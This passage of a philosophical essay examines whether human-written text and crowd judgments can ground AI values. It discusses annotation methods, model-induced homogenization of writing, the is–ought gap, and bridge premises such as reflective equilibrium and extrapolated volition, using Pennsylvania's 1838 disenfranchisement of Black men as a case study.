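Part of the gap may come from mistaken answers, since someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by accident, and one yes was enough for a violation. If each answer had a 5 percent chance of being a mistaken yes, about 14 percent of harmless items would count as violations. The feature judges reported 11 of the 12 features more often than the rule judges did, but the rule judges named features as reasons for their verdicts, so those who saw no violation had little reason to name any. Whatever the explanation, developers who build verdicts out of feature labels will get harsher verdicts than people would give.

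The Norm Bank contains verdicts made in a similar way. About 28,000 of its entries began as social media posts that crowdworkers had labeled for offensive or lewd content. The researchers rewrote each post as the act of posting it and marked the act as bad if the post had been labeled offensive. If the labeling experiment's result carries over, people would have condemned fewer of these posts if asked directly whether posting them was wrong.

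In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) consider a different choice, between recording what raters believe and having them apply someone else's policy. They asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the group that answered from personal feeling, pairs of members agreed on 74 percent of posts on average, compared with about 67 percent expected by chance. The group's Fleiss's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, was 0.20. A group with detailed guidelines reached 0.78, while a group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15.

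Detailed guidelines make raters consistent whether or not the policy is right. Guidelines that classed every complaint about a landlord as hateful could produce the same agreement. The advantage of written guidelines is that anyone can read them and object. Delphi was trained on personal judgments, like those a survey collects, but it returned a single verdict, as a policy would, with no written policy for users to dispute. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of middle ground, in which a dataset neither shows the range of opinion clearly nor applies one view consistently.

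The two teams use "descriptive" differently, so comparing the questions they ask annotators is easier than comparing their terms. Balagopalan and colleagues count both of Röttger and colleagues' methods as descriptive, because in both, annotators judge whether a post has a certain feature.

| Question put to a rater | What the answer records |
|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | The rater's own opinion |
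| Does this post meet the written criteria for hate speech? | The policy, as the rater understands it |
| Does this comment contain obscene language? | A feature that the rater perceives |
| Does this comment break the forum's rule? | A verdict under a rule that the rater may dislike |
| Should the forum have this rule? | A view about the rule itself, which neither experiment asked for |

Even an answer to the last question would only be one more opinion for a model to predict.

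### When model text joins the record

A widely used language model affects the writing it learned to predict, because people publish its output and later models train on that output.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in about 780,000 stories from Reddit, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the writing in all three varied less in complexity. In the abstracts, this variation had already been falling and began to fall faster. Greater use of AI predicted later declines in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. Trends like these can't prove that the models caused the change.

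An experiment gives firmer evidence. Researchers had three models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning barely changed, but the paper reports that the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. Among the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and type of text, the variance rose in one and fell too little to be statistically significant in another.

Polishing also made software that guesses people's traits from their prose more likely to classify the writers as older, as Democrats (even when they were Republicans) and as strongly concerned with morality. A researcher who tried to infer people's moral outlook from polished text would therefore be partly measuring the model's influence. These are effects on style, however, and the experiment doesn't show that polishing changes the opinions people state.

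Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyzes what happens when this process repeats. In his mathematical model, simple programs learn to predict each word from the few words before it, publish new text, and then learn from the updated public record. Rare expressions can disappear by chance. If a word makes up a share p of the record, the probability that it is missing from a new batch of M words is

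(1 − p)^M

In a batch of 10,000 words, a word that normally occurs once in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If each batch replaces the whole record, a missing word never comes back. Rare words are the most likely to disappear by chance, even though their expected share stays the same from one round to the next.

The long-run result depends on what gets published. Under the rule that Riis calls descriptive, the programs publish whatever they generate. If the record stabilizes, it contains only patterns that a program with a short memory can reproduce, and looking further ahead no longer helps anyone predict it. Under a "normative" rule, which rewards quality, correctness or novelty, longer patterns can survive. This sense of "normative" has nothing to do with ethics. The theorem covers only standards that require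 patterns beyond the programs' short memory, so the conclusion is partly built into the assumption. Riis doesn't claim that today's language models follow the same equations.

The same reasoning applies to moral opinion. Suppose 60 percent of published opinions call some act wrong and 40 percent call it acceptable. A model like Delphi, which gives one verdict, always answers "wrong". In each round, the model writes 10 percent of the new text, and people write the rest in proportion to the opinions already published. The minority's share shrinks by a tenth each round, to about 14 percent after ten rounds. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would leave the expected share at 40 percent.

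The outcome also depends on how much people take their opinions from what they read. If they kept their own views, the minority's share of published text would fall to 36 percent and stay there. But if they follow the record, the model's agreement with published opinion rises from 60 to 86 percent over the ten rounds, although the model hasn't changed. A researcher who saw only the rising score would conclude that the model had become better at describing people. To check this, the researcher would need the opinions of people the model had not influenced.

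## Can facts about human writing establish how an AI ought to behave?

Even if a model perfectly predicted the moral opinions of every population, with every minority view in its true proportion, its developers would still have to decide how it should act. The predictions couldn't settle that, because an argument about how an AI ought to behave needs at least one premise that isn't purely factual. The best-known challenges to this conclusion don't refute it, but it is narrower than some AI papers suggest. Facts about people can still matter, and a model trained on human text can still behave well.

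### Hume's observation

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the problem in *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then switch without comment to "ought" and "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how it could follow from statements that don't contain it.

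Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that purely factual premises never logically entail a moral conclusion. On another reading, Hume meant that we need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral ideas, but that once we have those ideas, we can draw moral conclusions from facts about how a person's character affects observers' feelings.

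The second reading supports training on human text less than the vast number of approving and disapproving remarks in a corpus might suggest. The feelings that matter to Hume come from considering someone's character from a shared point of view, without regard to one's own interests. A tenant's furious review of a landlord may not express such a feeling. Someone would have to decide which remarks do, since they aren't sorted in the corpus.

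### Moore's naturalistic fallacy

AI papers often call the is–ought gap the "naturalistic fallacy", a name that the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903 for something else. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, explains that Moore was naming a view he thought false, not a bad form of inference. The view is roughly that goodness is the same thing as some other property, such as being pleasant. The confusion is older than AI research. Kovesi, in *Principia Ethica Re-examined*, complains that philosophers in Hume's tradition took over Moore's book without justification.

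Suppose a developer infers that an answer is good from the fact that raters preferred it. Her conclusion doesn't follow from her premise, which is Hume's is-ought problem. Another developer defines a good answer as one that raters prefer. The conclusion does follow from his definition, so anyone who objects has to argue that the definition is wrong.

Moore's open-question argument tests definitions of "good" such as "preferred by raters". If that definition were correct, it would be pointless to ask whether an answer that raters preferred was good. But the question makes sense, especially since raters sometimes reward flattery.

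The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) reports no consensus on whether the argument works. One objection is that two words can differ in meaning but name the same property. "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", yet water is H₂O, and goodness might likewise be a natural property that we don't recognize from the word. If so, facts about that property would be moral facts. We would still have to find out which property it was, and studying word use alone might not help. People wrote a great deal about water before modern chemistry, but their texts didn't contain its composition. Chemists discovered that by experiment, and there is no agreed experiment for discovering what goodness is.

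### The missing premise

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, uses Moore's label but makes Hume's logical point. Let c be a conclusion and p the full set of premises offered for it. Write Nc if the conclusion is normative, Np if at least one premise is, and Gc if the conclusion is fully grounded in those premises, meaning that they supply all its support. Then, for every p and c,

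(Nc and Gc) → Np

Equivalently, if none of the premises is normative, then either the conclusion isn't normative or its normative part has no support from them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker give this example:

- Few people tell the truth.
- Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical.

The premise describes how people behave, and the conclusion evaluates that behavior, so the premise doesn't support the conclusion without an added norm, though the conclusion might still be true. The argument becomes valid if we add that whatever most people do is ethical. But if we instead add that people ought to provide whatever honesty their society lacks, the same fact supports telling the truth.

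### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Mimetic and anchored alignment differ in where a system gets its norms. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person. An anchored system would be honest because its designers had tied its behavior to honesty as something valuable in itself. It would still make the exceptions that moral philosophers usually allow, such as lying to a murderer about where a victim is hiding.

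Many systems that seem to learn how to behave only by imitating people also rely on an unstated standard of conduct. Researchers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, and it behaved well because the pedestrians did. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have become a "demon wheelchair". Someone who chooses polite pedestrians as the examples has already applied a standard of conduct.

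In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue that if developers keep bad behavior out of the training data, the machine's norms come from the developers' principles rather than from observed human values. They consider such filtering reasonable as long as the developers state and defend those principles.

Voting is another way to turn opinions into norms. One team used responses to the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, to choose between outcomes by a points-based vote. To conclude that the winning outcome is right, we have to assume that whichever outcome gets the most points is right. That assumption makes the argument valid, but it is doubtful because a majority can choose wrongly, as when delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

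Facts about opinion can still play a legitimate part. In some places, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, because everyone expects this and makes room. Elsewhere it would be dangerous. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose that one may act only on reasons that would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. A self-driving car that followed this principle would need data on what local drivers accept to determine whether the principle permits the maneuver, but the principle itself wouldn't come from their opinions. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker call combining a principle with facts about opinion in this way hybrid alignment.

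Anchoring a system to a principle doesn't show that the principle is correct. Kim and colleagues try to derive their principles from the logic of action. Suppose a shoplifter takes "I want this watch and can get away with stealing it" to justify the theft. To be consistent, the shoplifter must accept the same justification from everyone else, but if everyone acted on it, the shop would add security and nobody would get away with it. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone, because it starts with someone who takes certain reasons to *justify* an act, and justification is already a normative idea.

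### "Machines ought to have our values"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker concede that facts about people would yield normative conclusions if combined with the premise that machines ought to have our values. But they reject that premise for two reasons. Most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people don't want to have the values they observe in others.

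How well these objections work depends on what "our values" means.

| "Our values" means | People cheat | People don't want the values they observe in others |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | A strong objection | Relevant if people's wishes should count |
| What people approve of | Weak, since most cheats disapprove of cheating | Fails |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Weak, for the same reason | Fails |

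The objection about cheating works against a machine that copies people's behavior. It is much weaker against one that acts on what people approve of, because people who pad their expense claims usually think it's wrong. Slavery and racism, which the 2019 paper also mentions, are a better example against the second kind of machine, since some societies have condoned them as well as practicing them.

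The charge of self-defeat fails if "our values" means the values people endorse. If I dislike my neighbor's dishonesty, I endorse honesty, and a machine with the values I endorse would be honest. People's objections to one another's conduct show that they have standards their conduct doesn't meet, and a developer could aim to build an AI that meets those standards.

The charge of self-defeat needs an extra premise even when it is made against copying behavior. The fact that people don't want machines to behave like this shows that machines ought not to only if we assume that people's wishes about machines should count. That assumption is plausible, but it is the kind of premise that the paper says nobody may leave out. The 2019 version drops the charge and relies on the examples of bad behavior.

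### Why more data doesn't help

Gabriel makes the same logical point about methods that seem to avoid choosing principles. A system could learn from a moral expert, from the behavior of a large population, or from a simulated evolution that keeps the most moral agents. But developers would still need principles to decide who the expert is, whether the population includes sociopaths, and what makes one agent more moral than another.

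Someone who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to fit in or a misunderstanding, or may be trying to influence the AI's future answers. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) notes that the recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri concludes that no amount of further behavioral data would resolve the ambiguity, because the data would still show only what people chose, not what they ought to choose.

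This confuses two questions. The first is whether a rater chose on a whim or from conviction, which is a factual question about the rater. We could often learn more by asking for reasons, repeating the question a month later or explaining the options again. The second is whether anyone ought to act on the rater's conviction, a normative question that would remain even if we knew everything about the rater's mind.

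Philosophers call the factual problem underdetermination, because the same behavior fits many different sets of values. Take the man who bets his rent money, and suppose he does so on nine paydays out of ten. A common model of choice gives the probability that he bets as

1 / (1 + exp(−kd))

where d is how much more he values betting than paying the rent, and k is how reliably his choices follow his values. A negative k means that he tends to act against them. A probability of 90 percent requires kd to be ln 9, or about 2.2, but many pairs of numbers have that product.

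| k | d | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | He values betting more and usually acts on it. |
| 10 | 0.22 | He barely prefers betting but follows his preferences closely. |
| −1 | −2.2 | He values paying the rent more, but a compulsion works against him. |

Watching a thousand more paydays would give us a better estimate of kd, but it would never separate k from d. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that we can't uniquely determine both a person's values and how well they pursue them from their behavior. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because one very simple explanation is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, including their apparent mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions, such as which choices count as mistakes, and that we can't get these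 from behavior alone.

Written text contains excuses, regrets and explanations as well as choices. The gambler may post that he hates himself every payday and wants to stop, which makes the third row more likely. Such posts can therefore reduce underdetermination in practice, although people also write them to win sympathy.

Finding out what the man values and deciding whether the assistant should serve those values are separate problems. Even if a perfect brain scan showed that he values his rent more, we would still need a reason for the assistant to serve that value rather than obey his instruction. And we would still have to find out what his values are if everyone agreed that the assistant should serve them.

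### A corpus full of "ought"

Human writing contains norms as well as descriptions. People write that you ought to keep your promises and that lying is wrong, and moral philosophers argue for such claims. A model trained on this text may seem to have all the normative premises it needs.

Luca Rivelli replies to this idea in the proceedings of the *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025). A training algorithm treats "lying is wrong" as a pattern of words that occurs in certain contexts. If the corpus contains several conflicting moral theories, nothing in it determines which one the model should follow. If developers include only one theory, they have made the choice themselves. Rivelli adds that if older moral philosophers jumped from "is" to "ought" without explanation, as Hume complained, a model trained on their work will learn to make the same jump.

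Facts about what people have written don't by themselves establish how an AI ought to behave, regardless of how the model processes text. A record that millions of people have written "you ought to keep your promises" is factual, like a poll of moral opinion, even though it quotes a norm. The same is true for a person who reads all of that text. If they argue from the norm itself, they have already accepted it, and its appearance in print doesn't show that they were right to accept it.

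The word "ought" is a poor guide to whether a statement is normative. Most people would hear "The guard treated the prisoner cruelly" as a criticism, even though it doesn't contain the word.

Training can still *cause* a model to keep promises, because the is–ought gap concerns what justifies a norm, not how anyone comes to follow it. Spizzirri overlooks this difference when he discusses models that developers train on written principles. He calls the distance between matching a pattern and grasping a principle "the entire is-ought gap", but that distance is the facsimile problem. The is–ought gap would remain even if a model grasped a principle perfectly, because the principle could still be wrong.

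### Prior's puzzle

The logician A. N. Prior argued in 1960 that facts alone *do* entail normative conclusions. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, gives a version of his best-known example:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument from "tea-drinking is common in England" to "tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is valid, because "P or Q" follows from P whatever Q is. If the conclusion is normative, we have derived a norm from a fact. We might reply that such a mixed statement isn't normative. But from that statement and "tea-drinking is not common in England", it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. We would then have derived a plainly normative conclusion from two premises that aren't normative.

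Philosophers have tried many ways to repair the claim that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". One is to restrict it to simple conclusions, in which "ought" governs the whole sentence. Singer objects that this would exempt "either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread", which is also a claim about what ought to happen. Gillian Russell and Greg Restall instead defined normative and descriptive sentences by how their truth changes across formal models, but their definitions classify "all citizens ought to vote" as neither.

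Singer's own repair is to judge whether a conclusion is normative relative to the premises. He holds that no valid argument has non-normative premises and a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one that tells us what we ought to do in situations where the premises are true. In the tea example, anyone who accepts the premise learns nothing from the conclusion about how to treat New Zealanders.

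To prove this, Singer describes each possibility as a pair, consisting of a way the world could be and a norm that could apply to it. A statement is factual if changing only the norm never changes whether it is true. In this invented case, F is the factual statement that most writers condemn white lies, and O is the claim that an AI ought to avoid them.

| World and norm | F | F or O | O |
|---|---|---|---|
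| Most condemn them; the norm forbids them | True | True | True |
| Most condemn them; the norm allows them | True | True | False |
| Few condemn them; the norm forbids them | False | True | True |
| Few condemn them; the norm allows them | False | False | False |

F is true in the top two rows, where the norms differ. "F or O" is also true in both rows, so it follows from F, but accepting it rules out neither row and so leaves open which norm applies. Accepting O would settle that, but O is false in the second row, where F is true, so it doesn't follow from F. The general proof works the same way. A valid conclusion must hold in every pair where the premises hold, and factual premises leave every norm open, so the conclusion can't exclude any norm.

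Singer's proof assumes that any norm can be combined with any set of facts. A philosopher who identifies goodness with a natural property will say that one of the top two rows is impossible. Singer can answer that we may reason as if impossible combinations were possible, since the meanings of the words don't exclude them. His proof therefore shows what follows by logic, but it doesn't refute the view that moral facts are natural facts.

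Another of Prior's examples is more useful for AI. Undertakers are church officers, so if all church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too. Similarly, if all financial advisers ought to disclose conflicts of interest, a chatbot acting as a financial adviser ought to disclose them too. The fact that the chatbot is acting as an adviser extends the norm to it, but only for people who already accept the norm.

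In *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There*, Magnus and Mandle argue that we can choose rules of inference that either forbid or permit steps from facts to norms, so whether to recognize a gap is a practical question. A company could, for example, adopt the rule "if 90 percent of raters find a joke offensive, infer that the assistant shouldn't tell it". The rule would replace a premise, but the company would need to defend its choice of threshold and raters just as it would if they were part of a premise.

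### Searle's promise

In 1964, the philosopher John Searle offered a more natural example of an argument from a fact about what someone said to an "ought". Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." In ordinary circumstances, this means that Jones has promised. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones is obligated to pay and, other things being equal, ought to pay.

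Critics reply that the argument assumes we accept the practice of promising. An anthropologist could report that Jones owes Smith five dollars under the rules of Jones's society without agreeing that Jones ought to pay. Similarly, the rules of chess require a player to get out of check, but they don't show that anyone ought to play. Searle's defenders can answer that people who sincerely use the word "promise" have already accepted the practice.

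If Searle is right, some human writing does establish how an AI ought to behave. If a company promises in writing that its assistant will never sell users' messages, it has an obligation to build an assistant that keeps them private. The obligation exists because this company made this promise to these users. Promises in the training corpus, however many there are, bind the people who made them, not a model that has learned to predict the words. Even when a chatbot writes "I promise", it is unclear whether this could bind anyone except the company that offers the chatbot.

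### Proof and evidence

The is–ought gap concerns deductive proof, but most of our beliefs rest on weaker support. As Gabriel remarks, people could be mistaken, so their writing can't guarantee a conclusion about how an AI ought to behave. It may still be evidence, just as testimony is in court even though witnesses can be mistaken. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* defends the view that non-moral beliefs can justify moral ones without entailing them. Singer's proof covers only deduction, and he thinks each kind of non-deductive reasoning needs separate study.

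What people write might be evidence about right and wrong. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that some act is wrong, and that the chance of most writers condemning it is 90 percent if it is wrong and 30 percent if it isn't. Finding that most writers do condemn it should raise our estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. But if they would be just as likely to condemn it if it weren't wrong, perhaps because a taboo has outlived its purpose, their condemnation should leave our estimate at 50 percent.

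The corpus can show that writers condemn the act, but we can't get the 90 and 30 percent figures by counting opinions. Those figures describe how well opinion follows moral truth. To estimate them, we would need cases where we already had good reason to think an act right or wrong, such as slavery, and we would have to check how writers at the time judged it.

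## What would have to be added for human values to guide an AI?

Facts about what people write can't guide an AI without a bridge premise. This is a normative premise that links a fact about people to a conclusion about what an AI should do. Four such premises are based on people's considered judgments, the meanings of moral words, what people would want on reflection, and people's right to decide. Majorities can be wrong, so a good bridge premise should also give grounds for rejecting a majority's view. A useful test is whether it gives grounds for rejecting the Pennsylvania convention's vote to exclude Black men.

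### The Pennsylvania vote

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1790 gave the vote to freemen aged 21 or over who had lived in the state for two years and paid tax. Latzko explains in *The Disenfranchisement of Black Pennsylvanians in the 1838 State Constitution* that Black men voted in some counties but not in others. Officials in Philadelphia kept them from qualifying by refusing to assess them for tax. In June 1837, a convention revising the constitution voted 61 to 49 against a proposal to limit the vote to white men.

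That October, Democrats lost several elections in Bucks County, some very narrowly, and blamed Black voters. Opponents of Black suffrage held public meetings and sent petitions to the convention. In January 1838 the delegates debated the question again for several days, mostly repeating earlier arguments, and then voted 77 to 45 to insert the word "white". The state's voters approved the new constitution by 113,971 to 112,759. They were voting on a package of changes, so the result doesn't show how many favored the exclusion, though Latzko calls it the least controversial change.

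Suppose a language model at the time had predicted the delegates' votes perfectly. When asked whether Black men should lose the right to vote, it would have answered "yes" 45 percent of the time in June and 63 percent in January, although hardly anyone had offered a new argument in between. We can judge each bridge premise partly by whether it implies that the model should have followed that change.

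### Judgments as evidence

People's moral judgments may be evidence of what is right. If so, an AI should act on the view that the most reliable judgments support. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight gives a reason to accept something like this premise: we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment. W. D. Ross, quoted in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, compared the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people to the observations that support a natural science.

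Convictions, like observations, can be mistaken, and Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is the best-known procedure for correcting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it usually starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and reasonably well informed and don't stand to gain or lose. We then look for general principles that explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever has less support. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. It may seem plausible at first that whatever the majority wants is just, but this principle would let a majority override an individual's freedom of conscience, so Rawls kept freedom of conscience and revised the principle.

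In a narrow reflective equilibrium, people make only small changes to their initial judgments. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide one, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points" that an argument could overturn. Daniels's independence constraint requires a background theory to have some support apart from the judgments it is supposed to justify. Without it, people could make their prejudices look coherent by inventing a theory to fit them.

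A corpus contains many moral judgments, which are useful for reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that public opinion is a better source of judgments about particular cases than philosophers' opinions, because philosophers' commitment to a principle can distort their view of a case. But raw text mixes considered judgments with hasty and self-interested ones. Brophy compares raw text to people's unfiltered intuitions before they begin the method, and compares raters' preferences and chosen training examples to considered judgments. The second comparison is generous, since a crowdworker's quick choice between two answers may not meet Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. Brophy also criticizes developers who train a model on fixed written principles, because they don't revise the principles in response to difficult cases.

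Critics such as R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt object that reflective equilibrium only organizes the prejudices people start with. Defenders answer that filtering and background theories can remove prejudices. The Pennsylvania debate gives both sides some support.

Most of the delegates' judgments favor exclusion, but few meet Rawls's conditions. Tensions at the convention were extremely high, and both sides had something to gain. Democrats, who cast 58 of the 77 votes for exclusion, expected Black men to vote for other parties. The Whigs and Anti-Masons who cast nearly all the opposing votes had the opposite interest. Discarding the judgments of those with something to gain therefore removes much of the evidence on both sides, so the question has to be decided on the arguments.

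The majority could easily have reached a narrow equilibrium. Opponents of Black suffrage said that Pennsylvania had always been "a political community of white persons", and that principle fits their verdict. A wide equilibrium would have been harder to reach. John Sterigere, who led the campaign for exclusion at the convention, relied on a theory that Black people were naturally unfit to vote. His evidence was their "degraded" condition, which laws like the one he wanted would help to cause, so his theory lacked the independent support that Daniels requires.

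The excluded men also argued from the majority's own principles. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints part of a protest by Robert Purvis and a committee of Black Pennsylvanians. They reminded white citizens of their belief that all men are born equally free and that taxpayers should have representation. They asked why, if vice disqualified Black men, the same rule should not apply to white men. This is an example of people using accepted principles to correct a particular judgment.

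The protest also shows how the method can correct one error and miss another. The protest accepted that women couldn't vote, on the ground that ties of family and affection joined them to men who could. And a delegate could have restored consistency by giving up the belief that all men are born equally free instead of giving up the exclusion. Brophy replies that we can compare rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Such a comparison would count against Sterigere's claims about ability, but it is less clear how it would persuade someone who simply cared more about white people.

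Rawls had another test for such a person. He asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own race, wealth or talents. Anyone who might turn out to be Black would have a strong reason to reject the exclusion. But the result depends on how the chooser deals with risk. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that the economist John Harsanyi reached utilitarianism from a similar starting point, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. In an invented state where 3 percent of people would lose the vote, Harsanyi's chooser would accept the exclusion if each of the other 97 percent gained more than 3/97 as much as each excluded person lost. Rawls's principles protect basic liberties from that kind of trade, but we need a reason to prefer them to utilitarianism.

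### What moral words mean

An AI might not need to weigh judgments as evidence if the meanings of moral words already determined which acts are right. Jackson and Pettit argue in *Moral Functionalism* that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, the beliefs and habits of reasoning that people bring to moral questions. On this view, the bridge premise is that an AI ought to do the acts that have the property that fills the role of "right".

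Folk morality, on this account, has three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect ordinary descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral ideas to one another, as in "whatever is best is permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behavior. For instance, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

To turn these clauses into a definition, Jackson and Pettit join them into one long sentence, T, and replace every moral word in it with a variable. If xᵢ stands where "right" used to be, then

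y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

In words, y is right if and only if there are properties related to each other as folk morality requires, and y has the one that occupies the place of "right". The definition contains no moral words after "if and only if", so if it is correct, enough nonmoral facts determine the moral ones. It tells us how to identify the property of being right without already knowing which acts have it.

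A language model seems well placed to learn these roles. Parents teach children moral words by pointing to examples and showing how to reason about them and how to react, and a corpus has plenty of all three. The English "morally good" and the Croatian "moralno dobro" can share a meaning if they play the same role, and a multilingual model might detect that they do. Pock and colleagues, who think that models already have moral concepts, worry that post-training gradually removes the moral systems a model has learned and leaves only its developers' values. But they concede that the society a model represents is unjust and that text omits much of what cultures with strong oral traditions think, and they accept both as reasons for some post-training.

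A perfect model of current usage would not satisfy Jackson and Pettit either, because they base meaning on *mature* folk morality, which is what remains after debate has removed inconsistencies and indefensible attitudes. They illustrate this with the dispute over utilitarianism. Critics object that utilitarianism would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, and utilitarians try to show that we would accept this on reflection. A survey could show only how popular utilitarianism is, but utilitarians would win the argument if they could answer every such objection, because their theory would then fit our moral thinking as revised by reflection.

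In Pennsylvania, relying on past usage helped the wrong side. The losing candidates in Bucks County asked a judge, John Fox, to overturn the election results because Black men had voted. The state constitution of 1790 gave the vote to freemen and didn't mention race, so Fox had to decide whether Black men were freemen. He studied documents going back to William Penn's charter and ruled that Black men were not freemen, because he found no evidence that anyone had ever thought they had freemen's rights. An AI that took the meaning of "freeman" from past usage might have reasoned the same way.

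Debate could draw on other parts of the same usage. In a later speech in the Colored Conventions Project's records, J. J. Wright of Wilkes-Barre asked white citizens to act as though they believed in their own Declaration of Independence. He was asking them to apply "all men are equal" to everyone it described, which required no new moral vocabulary.

Mature folk morality is not simply the morality of the future, so a model could not reliably find it by extending past trends to predict where debate will lead. One delegate recalled that the convention of 1790 had removed the word "white" from the suffrage clause after a member objected that it was too vague. The delegates of 1838 added it, and Sterigere pointed out that seventeen or eighteen other state constitutions already had it. A model that extended this trend would have predicted more exclusion.

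We therefore need a way to tell whether moral thinking has matured or merely changed. Jackson and Pettit describe maturity partly as giving up attitudes that we "rightly" see we should give up, but "rightly" is a normative word. They also describe the mature theory as the one we will converge on. That avoids the word, but people can converge because of propaganda or fear. So the meaning premise depends on a further view about which kinds of debate improve moral thinking.

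Some philosophers also object that the meaning of "wrong" must stay fixed while we argue about what is wrong. Jackson and Pettit ask what else could fix it. Intending to mean what other people mean isn't enough, because one can intend that and fail. They admit that debate may never produce a single mature folk morality, in which case some moral disagreements would be only verbal. If Purvis and Sterigere had meant different things by "right", the theory would have given an AI no single answer about which to follow.

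### What people would want on reflection

The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. She argues that natural selection shaped our values through their effects on survival and reproduction, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched such truths. Her argument also challenges anyone who treats moral judgments as evidence. On her constructivist view, people have reason to do whatever follows from their values once they reason consistently and know the facts. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what evolutionary arguments like hers mean for AI and favor a parliamentary approach, in which several moral theories share influence.

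Constructivism suggests that an AI should serve the values people would have after better reasoning, not the ones they express now. According to Spizzirri, if people construct values by some procedure, developers need to give an AI that procedure more than the values people have constructed so far.

Yudkowsky proposed an early version for AI in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". *Societal and technological progress* (2025) quotes its definition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if we were more the people we wished we were and had grown up farther together. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the motive is that people are often confused, biased and self-destructive, so a superintelligence should not simply act on their present wishes.

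Human writing can supply the starting point for this extrapolation and many accounts of people changing their minds, but not the result, because nobody has completed the process. It also doesn't determine which changes count as improvements. People may change their views after learning history, joining a political party or losing a friend, and we have to decide which of these changes to include.

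*Societal and technological progress* objects to letting the wishes of imaginary, improved people override those of real people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* questions whether ideas of human flourishing would converge on one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for some disagreement because it counts only the extrapolated wishes that cohere, but it may therefore give no guidance on the questions that divide people most. A rule for resolving these conflicts wouldn't remove the difficulty because, as Spizzirri notes, preferences about how to resolve conflicts are also values, and people disagree about them too.

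Better information might have been enough for the Pennsylvania delegates, many of whom held false beliefs about Black people's abilities. If 16 of the 77 had changed their votes after learning the truth, the count would have been tied at 61. But some delegates may have wanted a white electorate for its own sake. Street's view implies that if such a delegate's values were fully consistent, he had reason to vote as he did, though we would have reason to oppose him.

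Coherent extrapolated volition goes further by asking what people would want if they had grown up farther together. Latzko's figures fit the idea that living near one another matters. Among delegates from counties where Black people made up at least 3 percent of the population, 23 of 47 voted for exclusion, compared with 36 of 48 from counties where they made up less than 1 percent. Political ties between local Whigs and Black voters might also explain the difference. Even if contact was the cause, choosing to extrapolate toward more contact rather than less needs a moral defense.

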